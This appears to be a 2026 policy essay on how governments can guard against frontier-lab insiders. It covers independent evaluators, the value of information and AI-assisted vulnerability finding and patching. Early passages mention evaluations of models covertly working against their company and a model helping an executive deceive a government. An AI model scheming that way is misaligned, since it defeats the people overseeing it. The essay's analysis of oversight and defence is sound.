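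OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Evaluators get the checkpoints, code and records that each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this is less than the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since an evaluator with a set list of records is less likely than an employee to come across something unexpected.

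Both labs have taken some steps to keep their promises, and Anthropic has come closer to doing so. But the teams are still tiny. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people could read only about one in every 250,000 tokens that 30,000 agents process, so they would need another lab's AI to choose what they read, as would a congressional committee with an agency's logs.

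A government worried about a coup has another reason not to rely on these evaluators yet. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models work covertly against the company, and whether the company would notice. A model that helped the chief executive deceive a government could pass that assessment. METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's practices as well as its models, but METR has no duty to look for a coup or to report to any government. Officials could ask for both duties in return for a contract. They could also ask that evaluators see how the lab divides its compute and which senior staff can use a model without monitoring.

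### When information becomes power

Better information helps a government withstand a lab only if somebody can act on it. For example, a tax authority might face a 20 per cent chance of an attack that would cost it $100 million. It can prevent the loss by spending $30 million to close its system for repairs. Without more information, it should take the risk, because the expected loss is 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million, less than the cost of the repairs.

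If the authority could find out for certain whether the attack was coming, it would pay for repairs only when it needed them. The expected cost would fall to 0.2 × 30 = $6 million, so the information would be worth 20 − 6 = $14 million. But if the authority had no engineers to make the repairs, it would lose $20 million on average whether it knew or not, so the information would be worth nothing.

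In general, if p is the chance of the loss, L its size and C the cost of preventing it, and C is smaller than L, perfect information is worth the smaller of pL and C, minus pC. Real information is often late or unreliable, which reduces its value, as these variations on the example show:

| Situation | Expected cost without information | Expected cost with information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
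| Certain warning, repairs cost $30 million | $20 million | $6 million | $14 million |
| Test misses 20% of attacks and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none | $20 million | $11.2 million | $8.8 million |
| Certain warning, but only after half the damage | $20 million | $16 million | $4 million |
| Certain warning, repairs cost $5 million | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Certain warning, repairs impossible | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |

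A fairly unreliable test done in time is worth more than twice as much here as a certain warning that comes late. The delay in telling Australia about the Medicare files was harmful for the same reason, at least if officials would have closed the portal sooner had they known earlier.

CAISI has often been able to test models but not to act on what it finds. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced Mythos and Fable off the market in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over what to do. Nobody in the government or the labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, so the government could use its power without relying on its own experts.

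Britain seems to do this better, though it has fewer labs of its own. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations. When AISI published its December results, the NCSC told organisations to take old systems offline if they could not maintain them and to deal with flaws within hours (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The advice was not new, and neither body can make a company follow it, but people who might act on the test results received them along with specific steps to take.

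A body without power can also pass what it learns to a body with power. A legislator who learns that a lab has hidden a model cannot raid the lab but can hold a hearing or tell a prosecutor. Insiders who expect this may not try to hide the model. CAISI's findings, however, now stay inside the executive branch, so nobody else can use them if the president's office decides to ignore them.

A government that can defend itself cheaply needs less information about the lab. If the repairs cost the tax authority only $5 million, it should make them without waiting for evidence of an attack. Even a perfectly reliable warning would then save it only $4 million on average. It might gain more by using the model to find and repair the flaws than by trying to learn what the lab's insiders are planning.

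## Whether use makes a government stronger, tested on cyber defence

A government that uses a frontier model to repair its own computers should become harder to attack, even if it learns nothing about what the lab's insiders are doing. Cyber defence is the best field to test this, because agencies have used restricted models for it since April 2026 and the flaws they fix can be counted. So far, the models have found flaws much faster than people have repaired them.

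### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a tax authority wants to remove a flaw that would let an intruder read anyone's tax return. The work has four steps:

| Step | What the model can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the code | Read all of it and list suspected flaws | Getting the code and enough tokens |
| Confirm the flaw | Build a test attack | Deciding whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do |
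| Write a fix | Draft one and test it | Getting the people who maintain the software to check and accept it |
| Install the fix everywhere | Help find the affected machines | Updating old systems, chasing contractors, and switching services off and on again |

If the authority wrote the software, its own staff can carry out all four steps. But governments buy much of their software or get it free. If the flaw is in Windows, the authority has to wait for Microsoft to fix it, however good the authority's model is.

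Organisations were slow to install patches before the new models arrived. A Verizon study cited by CISA officials found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be used by attackers, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Full fixes took a median of 43 days. In June 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Earlier federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. A former CISA official quoted in Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) doubted that the agencies, which number more than a hundred, could all meet the new deadline.

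Cyber defence also involves more than fixing flaws. CISA says intruders who reach the core of a network mostly get there by using valid passwords and badly chosen settings, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). An agency could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its records to someone with an administrator's password.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

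The largest public record comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos. After six weeks, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company said checking, reporting and fixing flaws now limited progress more than finding them did.

Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They found that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were in fact high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 such flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Each fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

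The backlog had grown by November. Anthropic's public ledger then listed 37,966 findings of all severities in open-source software but only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this a failure.

The comparison makes the maintainers look slower than they are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer by September, because people had to check them first. The ledger may also miss fixes, since it listed 202 in September while Anthropic claimed 421 on its own dashboard.

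Organisations that control their own code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. But the totals for Glasswing's partners also show a large backlog. By October the partners had found 129,000 flaws and Anthropic's scanning had found another 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported just over 9,300 patches, or roughly one for every 14 flaws. A patch can fix several flaws, and the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so the true share of flaws fixed could be quite different.

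ProPublica viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in May at which a manager said Mythos was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them. In April, it had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, a program that many governments use to store documents. Microsoft released patches for more than 200 flaws across all its products in June and more than 600 in July. A rich company can therefore quickly increase its capacity to patch flaws when it wants to, but every customer then has more patches to install.

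OpenAI claims much larger numbers for Daybreak, its own programme for cyber defenders. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that users of the company's scanning tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had judged another 500,000 to be fixed. The 70,000 are better evidence, because the software could count a flaw as fixed when the code was removed for reasons unrelated to security. OpenAI did not say how serious the flaws were, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked either number.

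OpenAI has also tried providing people along with the model. Its Patch the Planet initiative pays security researchers to confirm flaws in open-source projects, remove duplicate reports and prepare fixes before anything reaches a maintainer. In its first five days, the initiative identified hundreds of suspected flaws and had dozens of patches accepted. A ministry could provide the same help to a small agency that has a model but no security staff.

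A model can also waste defenders' time. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. They rejected 19, rated six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. One project is a small sample, but an agency with twenty engineers would not want to spend most of a week on reports like these.

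VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It argues that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the other flaws before anyone could use them. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing break-ins at organisations with and without access to such models, and no such comparison appears to exist.

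### What agencies have reported

Almost everything known about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from unnamed officials. According to Digital Today, Bloomberg reported on 30 April that the agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft software. The officials were impressed by the model's speed, but eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* notes that they did not say which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

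The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, every agency that installs the fix becomes safer. If it keeps the flaw secret for spying, those agencies stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. Since the agency reportedly also used Mythos for offensive operations, its work with the model may have strengthened the government's attacks more than its defences.

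*Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed Mythos had found the flaws during a test in which the government staged an attack on itself. The findings are useful only if someone then repaired the systems.

The record mostly shows other agencies, such as the Treasury, applying for access. Axios reported in April that agencies across the government were "clamoring" for Mythos. OpenAI said in June that it had arranged access to its cyber models for Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. It has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access for groups that include state and local governments. These reports cover requests for access and offers of it, but no agency seems to have published how many flaws it has fixed with a restricted model, or whether it now fixes them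 faster.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The closest thing to a public test of the whole chain came in October and involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers had noticed some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complicated to exploit. In early August 2026, the security company Calif built working attacks with help from frontier models, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reports from WIRED and The Guardian. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently.

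It took about 11 weeks to get from a working attack to a public fix, which came out on 21 October. OpenAI said it spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers, other companies and government bodies including CISA, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

Attackers moved much faster. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reported that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions. Most seem to have failed. But on 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and that the attacks had led to a breach of a network with ties to the US government.

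CISA gave agencies from 26 to 29 October to install the fix. They first had to find every copy of PHP, including those inside vendors' products. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP* added that they had to check whether an intruder had already got in, since an update does not remove an intruder. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. This is a good defence for a service that people can do without for a day.

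On 17 November the NSA's internal classified network went down. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said on television that some systems had failed to restart after the PHP updates, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". If Clayton is right, an agency with early access to Mythos and some of the government's best engineers still had trouble installing the updates, which is the step where a model helps least.

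### When the attacker gains more than the defender

Suppose an agency's software contains 200 serious flaws. The agency finds and fixes 40 a month, and has enough staff to fix 60. A model triples the number it finds to 120, but the agency can still fix only 60, so its monthly repairs rise by only half. It gains slightly more if it can pick out the worst 60, but not if it relies on inaccurate severity ratings.

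Now add an attacker who finds 10 of the same flaws a month without the model and 30 with it. If each side finds flaws at random and no new ones appear, then on average:

flaws the attacker can use = flaws the attacker has found × (1 − flaws fixed ÷ 200)

| Who has the model | Usable flaws after one month | Usable flaws after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 12 |
| Agency only | 7 | 3 |
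| Both | 21 | 9 |
| Attacker only | 24 | 36 |
| Attacker from the start, agency from the third month | 24 | 27 |

When both sides get the model at the same time, the attacker gains more at first. After a month it has 21 usable flaws instead of 8, even though the agency is fixing more than before. After three months the agency has repaired 180 of the 200 flaws, and the attacker is worse off than if neither side had the model. This result depends on the agency fixing flaws faster than new ones appear. If new software added 60 flaws a month, the agency would never reduce the total.

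In the agency's best case in the table, the attacker can use only three flaws on average but still has a 97 per cent chance of having at least one, which can be enough to get in. The agency therefore needs defences that still work after someone gets in, such as keeping the tax records on a separate network from the public website.

Real models do not find flaws at random. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving suppliers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before publication, because other models increasingly find the same ones. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, showing that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months.

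This overlap is a good reason for a government to want the lab's own model rather than an equally capable one from a competitor. If the two sides' copies tend to find the same flaws, each flaw the agency repairs is more likely to be one the attacker would have used. But the flaws the agency has found and not yet repaired are also the ones the attacker is most likely to know about.

The defender does best when it can search its code before releasing it, as Mozilla did, or when the attacker can't see the code at all. Secrecy is less reliable than it sounds. At the Microsoft meeting, one employee was reassured that attackers didn't have the company's source code, but colleagues replied that attackers had parts of it.

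Attackers do best against software like PHP, which is old, widely used and has to be updated by many different organisations. Publishing a fix for such software also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can work out an attack on anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

### Insiders with a newer model

Suppose a lab's insiders get a new model 90 days before the government does, and it finds a serious flaw on the first day. The government's copy finds the same flaw as soon as it arrives. If writing the fix takes 14 days, as Anthropic reported for open-source software, and installing it takes 43 days, the median Verizon reported, the insiders can use the flaw for 90 + 14 + 43 = 147 days.

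Giving the government the model at once would cut that to 57 days. Keeping the three-month lag but installing the fix in three days would cut it to 107 days. If the lag were one month, faster installation would save 40 days and removing the lag would save 30. The figures come from different kinds of organisation, and the PHP fix took much longer than 14 days to write, so this comparison is only a rough guide to which delay matters more.

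A government could plausibly withstand the insiders anyway, because many flaws can be found without the newest model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla, however, found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Even so, Anthropic agrees that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. A government that had used such models for a year would have fewer flaws left for the insiders to find.

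The government can also prepare for an attack without knowing which flaw the insiders will use. It can require employees to log in with a physical key instead of a password, store backups offline, and practise running pensions or air traffic control by hand. To seize power, insiders would have to disable many systems at about the same time and keep them disabled, so stealing one ministry's files would not be enough.

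The case against is that a newer model may find flaws that defenders have already dismissed. The flaws in PHP were known for about two years, and a Wiz researcher said no attacker could have used them, "at least, not a human one". Mythos can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that companies which fix only the most serious flaws may be underestimating this risk. Government agencies set priorities in the same way, and at the agency CISA studied, more than 60 per cent of flaws could wait until the next system update.

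A lab that searches other people's software for flaws builds up a list of those that haven't been fixed. By November, more than 30,000 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger were still secret. Some will be false alarms or duplicates, but an insider with that list could start planning an attack without running the model. A government with the same model would first have to find the flaws itself. Nobody has shown that anyone misused the list, and Anthropic has good reasons not to publish it before the maintainers can fix the flaws.

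The government could demand a copy of the list, limited to flaws in software it uses. That would remove the insiders' advantage with less effort than repeating the search. But it would also give the NSA many possible ways into other countries' computers, and create another copy that someone could steal. A defensive agency such as CISA would be a safer recipient, especially if it had to use the list for repairs and a congressional committee could check that it did.

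Which of the two cases holds depends largely on three assumptions. The first is how different the newer model's discoveries are. A government that keeps up with its repairs can manage with an older model if the newer one mostly finds the same flaws faster, but even prompt repairs will come too late if the newer one finds whole new kinds of attack. The second is whether the government can install fixes faster than new models arrive, and the third is whether it can keep its essential services running after a successful attack.

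The record of 2026 suggests that insiders with a three-month lead would get into some American agencies, since ordinary attackers already do. It is much less clear that they could keep the army, the banks and the power grid disabled long enough to take over. A government worried about this should probably spend more on backups and repairs for a few hundred essential systems than on getting a slightly newer model for every office.

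### Intelligence analysis, planning and weapons research

Other government work has limits like the one on repairs. If a model lets an intelligence agency write three times as many reports, but the foreign minister can read only ten a week, most of the extra reports will change nothing. Ten better reports would help more, and a model might well provide those. With a model, a military planner can spend an afternoon comparing hundreds of ways to move a division, but the army still has the same number of trucks.

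The calculation of the attacker's and defender's gains does not apply to intelligence. A fix stops attackers from using a flaw once everyone has installed it, whereas correctly predicting what a rival will do does not stop the rival from doing it. But a fix has to be installed on thousands of machines, while a government gets the full benefit of an intelligence report if one minister reads it and acts in time. A few weeks' lead in a negotiation could therefore matter a great deal.

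Having the same model may help a government with planning, much as it helps with finding the same flaws. The government could ask its copy how insiders might try to seize a ministry, and some of the answers would probably match the advice the insiders were getting. But the insiders could give their copy private information and choose a less obvious plan, so the government should use the answers to identify weak points to protect rather than to predict what the insiders will do.

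In weapons research, building and testing usually take much longer than the lag between two models. If a missile takes six years to develop and a newer model would save two months of design work, a three-month delay in getting that model hardly matters. Weapons software, such as the programs that steer a swarm of drones, is closer to the cyber case because a better version can go from a lab's computer to thousands of existing machines in a day.
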